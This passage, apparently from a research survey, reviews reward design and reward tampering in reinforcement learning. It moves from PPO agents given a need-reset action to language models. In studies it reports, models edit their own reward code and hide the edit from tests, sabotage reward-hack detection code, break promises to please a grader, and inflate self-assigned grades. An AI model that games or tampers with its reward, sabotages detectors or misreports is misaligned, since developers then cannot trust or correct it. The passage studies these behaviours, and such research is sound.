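Eureka's five searches train up to 400 candidate policies for each task, but the comparison uses only one human reward per task. Ma and colleagues retrained each winning reward five times, which removes some of the luck from the final score, and they used PPO settings that others had tuned for the human rewards. But they didn't let an expert train and revise hundreds of versions. The results therefore show that the whole search beats one published human reward, not that a language model would beat a person with the same computing budget.

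Lee and colleagues measured how the number of candidates per round affects the search's success rate. On two of their tasks, the rate was 0.20 with one candidate, 0.51 with two, and 1.0 with eight. Each candidate needs its own training run, so the search with eight candidates used eight times as many runs as the search with one.

A search can also waste runs on duplicate rewards. *Uncertainty-aware Reward Design Process* (2025) found that some of Eureka's candidates within a round were worded differently but computed essentially the same reward. More recent methods try to choose candidates more carefully. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RF-Agent*, arrange all earlier attempts in a tree and choose which branch to develop next, and report better results than Eureka on 17 control tasks. *R^2E* (2026) gives parallel writers different roles so they don't all produce the same idea. *Progress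 Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models* (2026) divides a task into short stages, because a single reward for a complex task tends to become complicated and need a long search.

*MLREF* (2026) sets a better standard for comparing such methods. It gives each method about 80 training runs, then trains the winning reward from scratch with five new random seeds. The same rule could apply to human experts, giving them about 80 attempts too.

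Equal budgets would not show how well a written reward carries over to new tasks, because these methods usually write a new reward for each task. Ma and colleagues note that the same reward can perform very differently with another learning algorithm, or with the same algorithm under different settings. The ability to write rewards may therefore transfer more reliably than any particular reward.

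### When the score leaves out part of the goal

Even with language models, a designer still has to define success. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) notes that Eureka's revisions depend on measures supplied by a user. When Ma and colleagues replaced the numerical score with a person's written comments while training a humanoid to run, the robot became slower but steadier. A large majority of 20 people who compared videos preferred it to the faster version.

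In the later study, Eureka's humanoids often succeeded in ways that broke the instructions. In one task, the robot was supposed to push a package gently to a target but threw it there instead. The success measure recorded only where the package ended up, so Eureka received no signal that the reward needed revising. Reward Design Agent could detect such behaviour from the videos. Its high scores for following instructions warrant some caution, because they were assigned by another language model, GPT-4.1, and similar judgements had guided the search.

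The package task also shows that a search that stops at full success can miss a better reward. Reward Design Agent reached a success rate of 1.0 within the first two rounds, but the robot was still leaning on the box with its torso and scored 0.30 for following the instructions. Three more rounds of revision raised that score to 0.68.

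## Whether learning agents exploit a reward they can reach

The robot that threw its package exploited an incomplete score, but it couldn't alter the system that computed the score. The theory of tampering covers agents that can alter that system, but mostly ones that plan well. PPO doesn't plan, so we need experiments to find out how it behaves when it can alter its reward.

### An action that resets the agent's needs

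In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer gave PPO agents three internal needs: to see new views, to pick things up and to open doors. Each need is a number between 0 and 1 that starts every episode at 0.5 and grows by a fixed amount per step. A new view lowers the first need by 0.1, while picking something up or changing a door's state resets the matching need to 0. The agent's drive, D, is the sum of the squares of the three needs, and its intrinsic reward on each step is the decrease in D. PPO learns from this reward plus the task reward.

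In the main task, DoorKey-8x8, the agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. Success at step t earns a reward of 1 − 0.9t/640. One of the agent's seven actions normally does nothing. For the tampering test, Metoyer made this action reset all three needs to zero, which is a form of input tampering.

Metoyer ran each setting with 20 random seeds, for two million steps per seed, and counted a seed as solved if the agent succeeded in at least 90 per cent of episodes over the last tenth of training. Some runs used normalization, which rescales PPO's estimates of how much better than expected each action turned out.

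| Task, growth of needs per step | Normalization | Solved without reset | Solved with reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey-8x8, 1/160 | On | 20 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| DoorKey-8x8, 1/160 | Off | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| DoorKey-8x8, 1/40 | On | 11 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| DoorKey-8x8, 1/40 | Off | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| KeyCorridorS3R1, 1/160 | On | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

In DoorKey, the agents solved 71 of 80 seeds without the reset action and 2 of 80 with it. In KeyCorridorS3R1, where the agent has to find a key, unlock a door and pick up a ball, the reset action stopped every agent from learning the task.

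### Why solving the task still paid more

The obvious explanation is that resetting paid better than solving the task, but it didn't. At the start of an episode the drive is D₀ = 3 × 0.5² = 0.75. Over an episode of T steps, the discounted intrinsic reward is

(D₀ − D₁) + γ(D₁ − D₂) + γ²(D₂ − D₃) + … + γᵀ⁻¹(D_{T−1} − D_T)

Every drive between the first and the last appears twice, with a minus sign and then, discounted by one more step, with a plus sign. Collecting the terms gives

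D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + … + γᵀ⁻²D_{T−1}) − γᵀ⁻¹D_T

A sum of squares is never negative, so both subtracted parts are at least zero and the total can't exceed D₀, or 0.75. A reset only makes the next drive zero, so the cap holds with the reset action too. ∎

Pressing repeatedly earns no extra reward, because the agent loses reward as its needs grow back. If each need grows by 1/160 per step, it reaches 0.1 in the 16 steps after a reset. The drive has then risen to 0.03, so the agent has lost 0.03 in reward, and the next press only returns that amount. The button in the corridor, by contrast, gave its full reward on every press.

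An episode that fails earns no task reward, so its return can't exceed 0.75. In DoorKey, the median shortest solution took 17 steps. With γ = 0.99, an agent that presses once and then follows a route of that length earns about 1.55. Needs grow on the way to the goal and can make the intrinsic reward negative, so the cap alone doesn't prove that solving is always better. Metoyer therefore calculated the returns of routes that solve the task on 200 layouts of each task. At the growth rates used with the reset action, the best route on every layout included one or two presses and earned at least 1.46.

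The margin narrows when needs grow faster. In DoorKey without the reset action, when needs grew by 1/20 per step, the shortest route earned 0.75 or less on 35 of the 200 layouts. Dropping the key and picking it up again once along the route raised the lowest return to 0.97. Metoyer made these calculations after the experiments, assuming that the agent sees the whole grid. The PPO agents saw only the area in front of them, and the best policy with that limited view is unknown.

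### A failure to learn

The agents with the reset action kept acting almost at random and didn't find a clever exploit. With seven actions, a policy's entropy can't exceed 1.946. At the end of training in DoorKey, the median entropy was between 1.84 and 1.94 in the four settings with the reset action, and between 0.07 and 1.14 in the matching settings without it.

An agent choosing uniformly at random would press the reset on 14.3 per cent of steps. The trained agents pressed it on 6 to 10 per cent of steps when needs grew slowly and on 19 to 27 per cent when needs grew quickly. They usually picked up the key but opened the door in only 14 to 17 per cent of episodes, and most episodes ran close to the time limit. When Metoyer replayed the final policies, they collected 93 to 96 per cent of the capped reward but less than half of what the best routes that solved the task earned.

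All but one of the 80 agents reached the goal at least once, half of them within about 27,000 steps. Of the 77 that reached it and later failed, only seven had ever partly learned to reach it, so most had not lost a skill. Metoyer suggests that random presses already kept the needs low and collected nearly all of the capped reward, which left PPO little to learn from except when to press. Frequent relief may also have masked the rare reward for reaching the goal. Metoyer did not test this explanation.

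With normalization on, agents trained on the task reward alone solved DoorKey in 11 of 20 seeds. Adding the slow-growing needs raised this to 20 of 20, but letting agents reset those needs lowered it to one of 20. With normalization off, agents with the task reward alone never learned the task, so that comparison can't show whether the resettable reward did further harm.

PPO's setting for encouraging random actions may matter a great deal, because the failed policies were so random. Metoyer didn't vary this setting, the learning rate or the network size, so the collapse might be specific to this configuration.

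### Charging for each press

Metoyer next made each press reduce the agent's reward, with slow-growing needs and normalization on. Learning-curve area is the average success rate over all of training, so it is higher for agents that learn sooner.

| Cost per press | Solved | Learning-curve area | Share of steps spent pressing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 20 | 0.042 | 6.1% |
| 0.01 | 3 of 20 | 0.147 | 4.3% |
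| 0.1 | 20 of 20 | 0.601 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 20 of 20 | 0.816 | 0.0% |
| No reset action | 20 of 20 | 0.901 | – |

In a smaller grid that Metoyer could solve exactly, the best policy doesn't press if the penalty for pressing is above 0.0114. At 0.01 it presses once and then walks to the goal, but most of the PPO agents kept pressing and failed. Metoyer tried no penalties between 0.01 and 0.1, so the result doesn't show at what penalty learning recovers.

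The penalty also depends on the simulator detecting every press. A designer who could detect every press in a real system might be able to block the action instead of penalizing it.

### Predictions that failed

Metoyer wrote down predictions before each round of training, and nine of the 23 were wrong. With a penalty of 0.1, Metoyer predicted that only three of 20 seeds would solve the task and 17 would keep tampering. All 20 solved it, though seven still tampered at least once per episode on average.

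Most of the other failures concerned farming (dropping the key and picking it up again) by agents without the reset action. In DoorKey with normalization on, farming became more common as needs grew faster, rising from none of 20 seeds at 1/160 per step to nine at 1/40 and 18 at 1/30. Metoyer expected the same pattern in KeyCorridorS3R1 and predicted that 12 of 20 agents would farm at 1/20. None were farming at the end of training, although many had farmed for a while early on.

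A formula for how attractive farming should be to agents also failed. It predicted that lowering the discount factor would leave at most two of ten agents farming, but seven farmed, the same number as before the change. Another possible explanation was that agents form the habit of farming before they find the goal. To test this, Metoyer started some agents in the goal's room early in training. Ten of 20 still farmed, compared with nine of 20 without this change.

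Farming brought the agents no net gain in intrinsic reward. It kept one need low but left the other two near their maximum, and the farming agents that Metoyer examined most closely lost more than one point of intrinsic reward per episode. With normalization off, agents no longer farmed the capped reward, but they still farmed an uncapped bonus in all 20 seeds, picking up objects about 297 times per episode.

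Making needs grow back over time to create urgency had no clear benefit. Agents whose needs grew by 1/160 per step first solved DoorKey after a median of about 312,000 steps, compared with 283,000 for agents whose needs never grew. Metoyer attributes the agents' speed to rewarding them once for each useful action, such as picking up the key.

### A reward chosen by search

A designer could instead search for an intrinsic reward, as Singh and colleagues did, and hope that the search finds one without this weakness. Metoyer tested this approach in *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*. Each candidate reward included needs for four events: seeing a new view, picking something up, dropping it, and changing a door or opening a box. Each need had a weight, an amount of relief and a rate of growth, so 12 numbers defined each candidate.

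Metoyer searched with CMA-ES, which repeatedly draws candidates and shifts later draws towards the better ones, and with random search, which draws them all independently. Each method tried 120 candidates on DoorKey-8x8 and UnlockPickup, with three seeds per task. Metoyer then retested the top three from each method on new seeds and kept the best one. The searches and retests took 1,560 training runs.

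The final comparison used 20 new seeds per task. KeyCorridorS3R2 had played no part in the search. The table gives learning-curve areas, with the number of seeds solved in brackets:

| Reward | DoorKey-8x8 | UnlockPickup | KeyCorridorS3R2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found by CMA-ES | 0.837 (20) | 0.349 (8) | 0.457 (4) |
| Found by random search | 0.867 (20) | 0.294 (3) | 0.298 (0) |
| Task reward only | 0.286 (8) | 0.003 (0) | 0.004 (0) |
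| Novelty bonus | 0.603 (17) | 0.006 (0) | 0.064 (0) |
| Hand-designed needs | 0.903 (20) | 0.073 (1) | 0.768 (20) |

The CMA-ES reward transferred better than the task reward, the novelty bonus and the random-search reward. But it solved the new task in only four of 20 seeds, while the hand-designed needs from the earlier study solved it in all 20. The hand-designed reward had extra information in KeyCorridorS3R2, because it counted only picking up the key and opening the locked door. On UnlockPickup, where it used general events, it did much worse than the CMA-ES reward.

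The CMA-ES reward counts only the first pick-up, the first drop and the first door or box change in each episode. Only its reward for new views recovers after being used up. KeyCorridorS3R2 has several doors, so an agent may use up its reward for opening doors before it reaches the locked one. Metoyer suggests this may explain the weaker transfer but didn't record the door events needed to check it.

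The search scores also overstated how well CMA-ES had done. All three of its finalists scored lower on fresh seeds, with the best falling from 0.707 to 0.587, while all three random-search finalists scored higher. The CMA-ES and random-search rewards did not clearly differ on the two training tasks. Good rewards may have been common. If four yes-or-no choices mattered most, as Metoyer's later analysis suggests, about one random candidate in 16 would get them all right, or seven or eight out of 120.

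Metoyer then trained new agents on DoorKey with the CMA-ES reward, with and without a free reset action. Before these runs, Metoyer calculated that pressing reset at the start of an episode would give a reward of 0.64 and predicted that learning would collapse. With the reset action, the mean learning-curve area fell from 0.829 to 0.136, and the number of solved seeds fell from 20 to four. These agents did worse than agents trained on the task reward alone, although the two groups used different seeds. By the end of training, they again pressed reset less often than chance, on 7.9 per cent of steps.

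The search had measured task success correctly throughout, since no agent could alter the count. This didn't protect against tampering, because the reset action was absent during the search, so nothing in the search favored rewards that could withstand it. Metoyer recommends including foreseeable exploits in the environments used for a search, but didn't test whether this works even for the reset, and it can't cover exploits nobody foresees. The transfer result rests on one unseen task, and the tampering result on one reward in one small grid world, with the same PPO settings as before.

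### Feedback on an action the agent did not take

Decoupled approval removes the incentive to tamper without requiring a list of exploits. Researchers at DeepMind tested it in REALab, a simulated three-dimensional world described in *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020). Feedback passes through movable blocks, which record it by their positions. An agent can corrupt its own feedback by pushing the blocks, much as a real agent might interfere with a sensor or a supervisor.

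Uesato, Kumar and colleagues set out the remedy in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (2020). At each step the agent draws two actions independently from its policy. It carries out one of them, a, and asks a supervisor about the other, b. The supervisor's approval reflects how good b would be in the long run, so the agent doesn't need to add up later feedback. A simple version of the update is

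α × F × ∇ log π(b | s)

where F is the feedback that arrives. Suppose the true approval is A(b) and carrying out a adds an error c(a), so that F = A(b) + c(a). Because the agent drew a and b independently, the average effect of the error is the average of c(a) multiplied by the average of ∇ log π(b | s). The second average is zero, because the probabilities of all the actions always add up to 1 and can't all rise together. The error therefore adds noise but doesn't favour any action. ∎

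Suppose the supervisor in the corridor gives 1 for walking and 0 for pressing the button, and pressing adds 10 to any feedback the agent receives. An agent that receives feedback on the action it carries out gets 1 for walking and 10 for pressing, so it learns to press. If the agent uses decoupled approval and starts out equally likely to walk or press, half of the feedback on each action includes the extra 10. Walking then averages 6 and pressing averages 5, which preserves the true difference of 1.

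In the REALab experiments, standard agents learned to tamper with the blocks, while agents with decoupled approval learned the intended task. Decoupled approval needs a supervisor who can judge an action without seeing its results. It can fail if tampering affects some answers more than others. If the button added 10 only to answers about pressing, those answers would average 5 and answers about walking would average 1, so the agent would learn to press.

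### Language models that edited their own reward

Language models can read and change files, including code that determines their reward. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model that learns easy ways to game a score will go on to tamper with it. They trained an assistant on a series of tasks that began with flattering users' political views and progressed to altering a checklist to make unfinished work look complete. They then gave the model access to a mock version of its own training code, which it had not been trained to change.

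The model edited its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials, or 0.14 per cent. In seven of those trials it also changed the tests that might have revealed the edit. A model that had not gone through the series never edited its reward in 100,000 trials, so its true rate is probably below 0.003 per cent. Training the model not to game the early tasks reduced the tampering but didn't eliminate it.

This was reward-function tampering, and the experiment showed that gaming could spread from milder forms to a case outside the training. But the researchers had designed every stage to reward gaming, and the reward code was part of a mock-up. The rate is therefore weak evidence about ordinary training or the much more capable models of 2026.

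In November 2025, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic studied a more realistic case in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on programming environments from Anthropic's own training that were open to such cheating. As the model learned to cheat, it also became more likely to behave badly in situations it had not trained on. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work in 12 per cent of cases.

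Most of what the model learned was ordinary reward hacking, since cheating on a programming test exploits a weak check. The sabotage is closer to tampering, because developers could use a detector like the one it sabotaged to decide what to reward. The study shows that learning to cheat can cause wider misbehaviour, but not how often this happens in normal training, because the researchers supplied the information about cheating and chose environments they knew to be vulnerable.

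After standard safety training on chat-like conversations, the model behaved well in similar conversations but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. Inoculation prompting, in which the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting, worked better. The model still cheated, but its wider misbehaviour fell by 75 to 90 per cent. However, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites later work in which inoculated models still generalized in undesirable ways.

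### Changing what a model believes about its grader

A model can cheat out of habit, without any thought of reward. Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, studied whether training also makes models aim to please their grader, the automated process that scores them. If the grader rewards what the developer wants, a model that aims to please the grader behaves exactly like one that aims to please the developer, so good behaviour can't show which aim a model has.

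The researchers therefore changed what the model believed. They made two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one copy's documents, the grader prefers one style of code and users prefer the opposite style. The other copy's documents reverse these preferences. If R is the rate at which a copy uses the first style, the measure is

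R(grader prefers it, users don't) − R(users prefer it, grader doesn't)

A positive difference means that the model sides with the grader. An earlier version described only one party's wishes. It didn't work because models assumed that the party they cared about wanted the same thing, so they changed their behaviour whichever party the documents described.

To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b to favour the grader, the user or the developer. The measure usually identified the right party, except for the version trained to favour users, which leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four tests. The researchers attribute this to weak training, since the original model already favoured the grader.

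They then applied the method to four checkpoints (saved stages) from a training run of OpenAI's o3 without safety training. Across 14 coding tests, later checkpoints favored the grader more strongly over users, the developer and a fictional European law. Conflicts that didn't involve the grader changed much less, which is evidence that later checkpoints weren't simply better at learning from the documents. The trend was clear in two of the four main tests and mixed in the other two.

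Another experiment set honesty against finishing a task. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain tool, and breaking the promise let it finish. The documents described either a grader that rewards finishing and a developer that wants honesty, or the reverse. The table shows how often the model broke its promise:

| What the model had learned about the grader | Early checkpoint | Late checkpoint |
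|---|---|---|
| It rewards finishing the task | 40% | 87% |
| It rewards honesty | 24% | 9% |

The difference grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. The late checkpoint already broke its promise at close to the 87 per cent rate before it saw any documents, so the documents' main effect was to make it more honest when it believed the grader wanted honesty. A second test, which tempted the model to falsify a report, gave a similar pattern.

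None of this is tampering, because a model that breaks a promise to please its grader doesn't alter the grader. But the results bear on Turner's doubt that ordinary training would make reward a model's main aim. At the late checkpoint, beliefs about reward had a large effect on behaviour, at least in these tests. The method can't show whether the model values the grader's approval for itself or as a means to something else. The tests also cover only situations the researchers chose, and the checkpoints come from one run without the safety training that a released model would receive.

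Models that have learned to hack rewards appear to be influenced more by the grader. In a test of one coding style, Højmark and colleagues measured an average shift towards the grader of 33 percentage points in the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 in a version trained to hack rewards. In Kimi K2.5, another open model, the shift rose from 2 points to 15 after such training.

Anthropic found internal signs that Claude Opus 4.8 was aware of a grader in about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes, even when neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned one. In Claude Fable 5, suppressing the internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its training reward. This is direct evidence that the representation helped the model earn reward, but not that reward was its overall goal.

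In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, the LessWrong contributor vigji (2026) tried to repeat the main experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The effect did not appear. Olmo 3 differs from the original model in many ways, including its training, so the comparison can't identify which difference matters.

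### Why a habit of seeking reward might spread

One possible explanation is that reinforcement learning strengthens only what a model already does some of the time. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) borrows an idea from population genetics to predict how behaviours spread under GRPO. If a behaviour appears in a fraction p of the model's attempts and its average normalized advantage is Ā, the weight behind it changes in each batch by

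Δθ = κη × p × Ā

where κη is a constant of the training method. Suppose there is only one alternative, and the behaviour scores g standard deviations above it. The average advantage is then (1 − p)g for the behaviour and −pg for the alternative. The logarithm of the behaviour's odds therefore rises by

2κη × g × p(1 − p)

per batch. For the same g, a behaviour as rare as the tampering in the 2024 experiment, at 0.14 per cent, would spread about 180 times more slowly at first than one that appears half the time. A behaviour that never appears can't spread at all. The team behind the report compared predicted and actual gains across 318 training runs. It found that the frequency of a behaviour before reinforcement learning helps predict its later frequency, but that training can change it dramatically.

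Variety in training could give reward-seeking an advantage over narrower habits. A model might train equally on 50 kinds of task, each with its own shortcut. Any one shortcut would then be reinforced in only 2 per cent of the training, while working out what the grader rewards could be reinforced in all of it. The post *Physics of RL* describes a mathematical toy model in which enough variety can make reward-seeking dominate even if it starts out very rare.

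*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) develops a more general account called Trait Selection Decomposition, which measures the separate training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The researchers tested it on several models and training methods. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

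Developers could use such a framework to find which part of training to change before a trait becomes common. But it only tracks traits that someone has already defined and can recognize in the model's behaviour. A model that tries to work out what its grader wants in every task may never have had a chance to alter the grader, so measuring how often it does this doesn't show how often it would alter the grader if it could.

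## Whether language models can learn from rewards they give themselves

Training a language model to reason usually requires something to check its answers, such as a person, an answer key or a program. Many questions have no such check, so researchers have tried computing the reward from the model's own outputs. This puts the model in much the same position as the corridor agent with its button, because training changes the outputs that determine the reward.

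### How a model computes its own reward

The most direct method is to let the model grade itself. The reward is r = g, where g is a score the model writes after answering. *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan and colleagues, 2024) describes an early example of a model that learned from judging its own responses.

A second method compares answers with one another. In *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), short for test-time reinforcement learning, the model answers the same question N times, and each answer y earns

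r(y) = 1 if y matches the most common of the N answers, and 0 otherwise

Other methods reward confidence. Before writing each token, a language model gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Intuitor (2025) rewards "self-certainty", the distance between these probabilities and a uniform guess. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, give the formula as

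r(y) = (1/n) Σ KL(U ‖ πₜ), with KL(U ‖ πₜ) = Σ (1/V) × log[ (1/V) / πₜ(v) ]

The first sum runs over the n tokens of the answer, and the second over the V tokens of the vocabulary. πₜ(v) is the model's probability for token v at step t, and U gives every token the same probability, 1/V. Similar methods reward low entropy, r(y) = −(1/n) Σ H(πₜ), or the probability of the whole answer, which is the product of its tokens' probabilities. With a vocabulary of only four tokens, a single step would earn:

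| Probabilities of the four tokens | Self-certainty | Negative entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0 | −1.39 |
| 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.43 | −0.94 |
| 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 2.08 | −0.17 |

None of these formulas includes the correct answer, so a model can learn something useful from them only if its answers are more likely to be correct when it grades them highly, agrees with itself or is confident.

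### Grades that set the reward

Africa and Ting's proof that pressing a button beats working applies directly to a model that grades itself. The model chooses an answer and a grade together, and its reward is the grade. Giving itself a grade of 1 is equivalent to pressing the button, because the model can always do this and receives a reward of 1 whatever its answer. An honest grade gives it less reward whenever the answer is imperfect.

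Africa and Ting tested this on Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B with three tasks: judging whether a film review is positive, single-digit arithmetic, and summarizing a news article in one sentence. Each run lasted 500 rounds and cycled through 100 examples. The researchers used a simple policy-gradient method and compared three conditions:

| Condition | Does the model grade itself? | What sets the reward |
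|---|---|---|
| Control | No | Measured accuracy |
| Honest | Yes | Measured accuracy |
| Selfgrade | Yes | The model's grade |

The Honest and Selfgrade conditions used the same prompts, so any difference between them comes from the link between grade and reward. On summaries, the self-graded Llama model's reward rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed near 0.05. In the control condition, both were about 0.20.

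Grade inflation, the average grade minus the average accuracy, reached about 0.92 on summaries in the Selfgrade condition. It was about 0.55 in the Honest condition, where inflating the grade did not increase the reward. The link to reward therefore accounts for roughly 0.37 of the inflation, and the rest is ordinary overconfidence. Part of that overconfidence may come from the accuracy measure, ROUGE, which counts the words a summary shares with a reference summary, so a good summary that uses different words scores low. On film reviews, where the right answer is clear, inflation was only about 0.20 in the Selfgrade condition. In the Honest condition, it was near zero or negative on both reviews and arithmetic.

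Mistral-7B inflated the grades it gave its own arithmetic but still got 75 per cent of the sums right. Africa and Ting suggest that a capable model may treat the task and the grade as two sources of reward. A simpler explanation is that it could already add, and nothing in the training taught it to stop. Because the reward didn't depend on the answer, the experiment shows how easily a model learns an exploit that always earns the full reward. It doesn't show what happens when a self-grade is only one part of a larger reward.

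Using measured accuracy as the reward removed the model's incentive to inflate its grades. Africa and Ting warn that this may not be enough for a model that understands its situation, since it could still inflate its grades to influence whether people deploy it.

### A right vote and a wrong one

Majority voting takes the grade out of the control of any single answer. Suppose a model answers each of two questions eight times. The correct answer to the first is 12, and five of the eight answers are 12. The correct answer to the second is 7, but five answers are 9. As in the earlier example of comparisons within a group, training depends on how far each reward lies above or below the average:

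| Question | Answer | Times given | Vote reward minus average | Verified reward minus average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 (correct) | 5 | +0.375 | +0.375 |
| First | 15 or 9 | 3 | −0.625 | −0.625 |
| Second | 9 | 5 | +0.375 | −0.25 |
| Second | 7 (correct) | 2 | −0.625 | +0.75 |
| Second | 4 | 1 | −0.625 | −0.25 |

On the first question, the vote trains the model exactly as an answer key would. On the second, it makes the wrong answer more likely and the correct one less likely.

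He and colleagues calculate that fully optimizing the reward from one vote, with a penalty of weight β for moving away from the current policy, would multiply the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/β). With β = 1, a majority of 62.5 per cent would grow to 82, 92 and then 97 per cent over three rounds. On the second question, the correct answer would fall from 25 per cent to about 2 per cent. A real update changes the policy less than this, but He and colleagues prove that the majority's share still approaches 100 per cent if every update increases it and the same answer keeps winning. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) reaches a similar result.

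Taking more samples makes a majority vote more consistent, but it doesn't correct the vote when the model favours a wrong answer. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates the error due to chance in sampling from the error due to the model's own preference. If a question has two possible answers and the model gives the correct one 60 per cent of the time, a vote of 25 samples is right about 85 per cent of the time. If the model gives the correct answer 40 per cent of the time, the vote is right only 15 per cent of the time, and taking more samples lowers that further.

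### Gains compared with verified answers

Zuo and colleagues trained models on a benchmark's questions without the answers, then tested them on the same questions. The table gives the percentage of single attempts that were correct before and after training. AIME and AMC are American mathematics competitions, MATH-500 contains 500 competition-style problems, and GPQA contains graduate-level science questions.

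| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.9 → 46.7 | 57.8 → 69.1 | 82.3 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 53.0 |

The gains were large in mathematics and small or absent in science. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the first result amounts to solving about 12 problems instead of 4. Training on one benchmark also improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the others, so the model did more than settle on answers to the questions it had practised.

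In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) compared rewards based on majority voting with rewards based on verified answers. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on three sets of problems and tested it on competition problems it hadn't trained on. With two of the training sets, majority voting matched the best accuracy from verified answers. With the third and hardest, DAPO, it reached about 75 per cent of the final accuracy from verified answers. With all three, majority voting at its peak roughly doubled the original model's accuracy.

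In *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base for 20 steps with rewards based on either majority votes or verified answers, using the same questions at each step. Single-attempt accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 23.7 percentage points with majority-vote rewards and 26.2 with verified answers. The gap was larger for a vote over 64 attempts, whose accuracy rose from 74.7 to 77.2 per cent with majority-vote rewards and to 84.5 per cent with verified answers.

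### Telling sharpening from new learning

That difference is expected if training with majority voting mostly "sharpens" a model, making it give its most common answer more often. Sharpening moves the accuracy of single attempts towards the accuracy the model already had by majority vote. One test for gains beyond sharpening is therefore whether the trained model's single attempts are more accurate than the original model's majority vote.

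By this test, training does more than sharpen the model's answers to each question separately. He and colleagues report that the original Qwen2.5-Math-7B answered 50.8 per cent of a set of competition problems correctly when its answers were chosen by majority vote over 1,024 attempts. After majority-vote training, its single attempts were right 68.1 per cent of the time. If training on each question had affected only the answer to that question, it could not have turned so many wrong majority answers into correct ones.

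Learning must therefore transfer from one question to another. He et al. tested this directly by training Qwen3-1.7B-Base on one problem at a time, with a reward for low entropy. In 22 of 25 cases, training strengthened the model's existing tendency, whether right or wrong. They then trained the model, one problem at a time, on six problems for which the highest-reward answer was mostly wrong, and tested it on two others. Both test answers changed from wrong to right. But the researchers had chosen test problems for which the highest-reward answer was already usually correct, so the model had probably become more confident in general, which helps when its existing tendency is right.

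Wilson and colleagues explain why wrong votes may do little damage. Every question in a batch changes the same parameters, and with practical batch sizes a question's own contribution made up less than 1 per cent of the change in the model's answers to it. The damage depends on whether the errors push in a common direction. If 64 wrong votes each push by one unit, the combined push is 64 units when they all push the same way, but only about 8, the square root of 64, when their directions are unrelated.

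The researchers measured these directions in five models and found that the errors of majority votes were about as unrelated as those of a random reward. In the first training batch of Qwen3-4B-Base, the majority was wrong on 76 questions, yet the update from the whole batch still favoured the correct answer on 82 per cent of them. The average direction of the update also stayed the same when the researchers reversed 20 per cent of verified rewards at random. Reversing the same share by a single rule based on answer length reduced the update's match with the correct direction from 1 to 0.29, where 0 means no relation.

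The effect also appeared on unseen problems. Of the 66 hardest MATH-500 problems for which the original model's majority answer was wrong, 13 had a correct majority answer after 20 steps, about three times as many as fresh sampling alone would produce.

Better answers on unseen problems don't prove that a model has learned new mathematics. He et al. cite work that attributes early gains to learning the expected answer format, and Wilson et al. note that Qwen models improve even with rewards unrelated to correctness. A careful test would include a run with random rewards and a model from another family. It would also include problems that the original model fails in all of, say, 1,000 attempts, because sharpening can do little when the model almost never produces a correct answer.

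### How training collapses

Longer training usually makes performance worse. On DAPO, the accuracy of the model trained by Shafayat and colleagues peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, just as its reward for agreeing with itself suddenly rose. The model had begun to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every question. This maximizes the reward, since identical answers always agree. In *Co-rewarding* (2025), a model trained by majority vote reasoned correctly through a problem and then gave "0" as its final answer.

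Such an exploit is harder for a model to find than giving itself a high grade, because "0" can win only where the other answers disagree. If one of eight answers is "0" and the other seven are 12, the "0" earns nothing. But if a hard problem gets two zeros and six answers that all differ, the zeros win. This may be why harder problems lead to earlier collapse, and why keeping only the easiest third of DAPO let Shafayat and colleagues avoid collapse for three passes through the data. Once "0" wins on many questions, the errors also share a direction, and Wilson and colleagues expect majority voting to fail under that condition.

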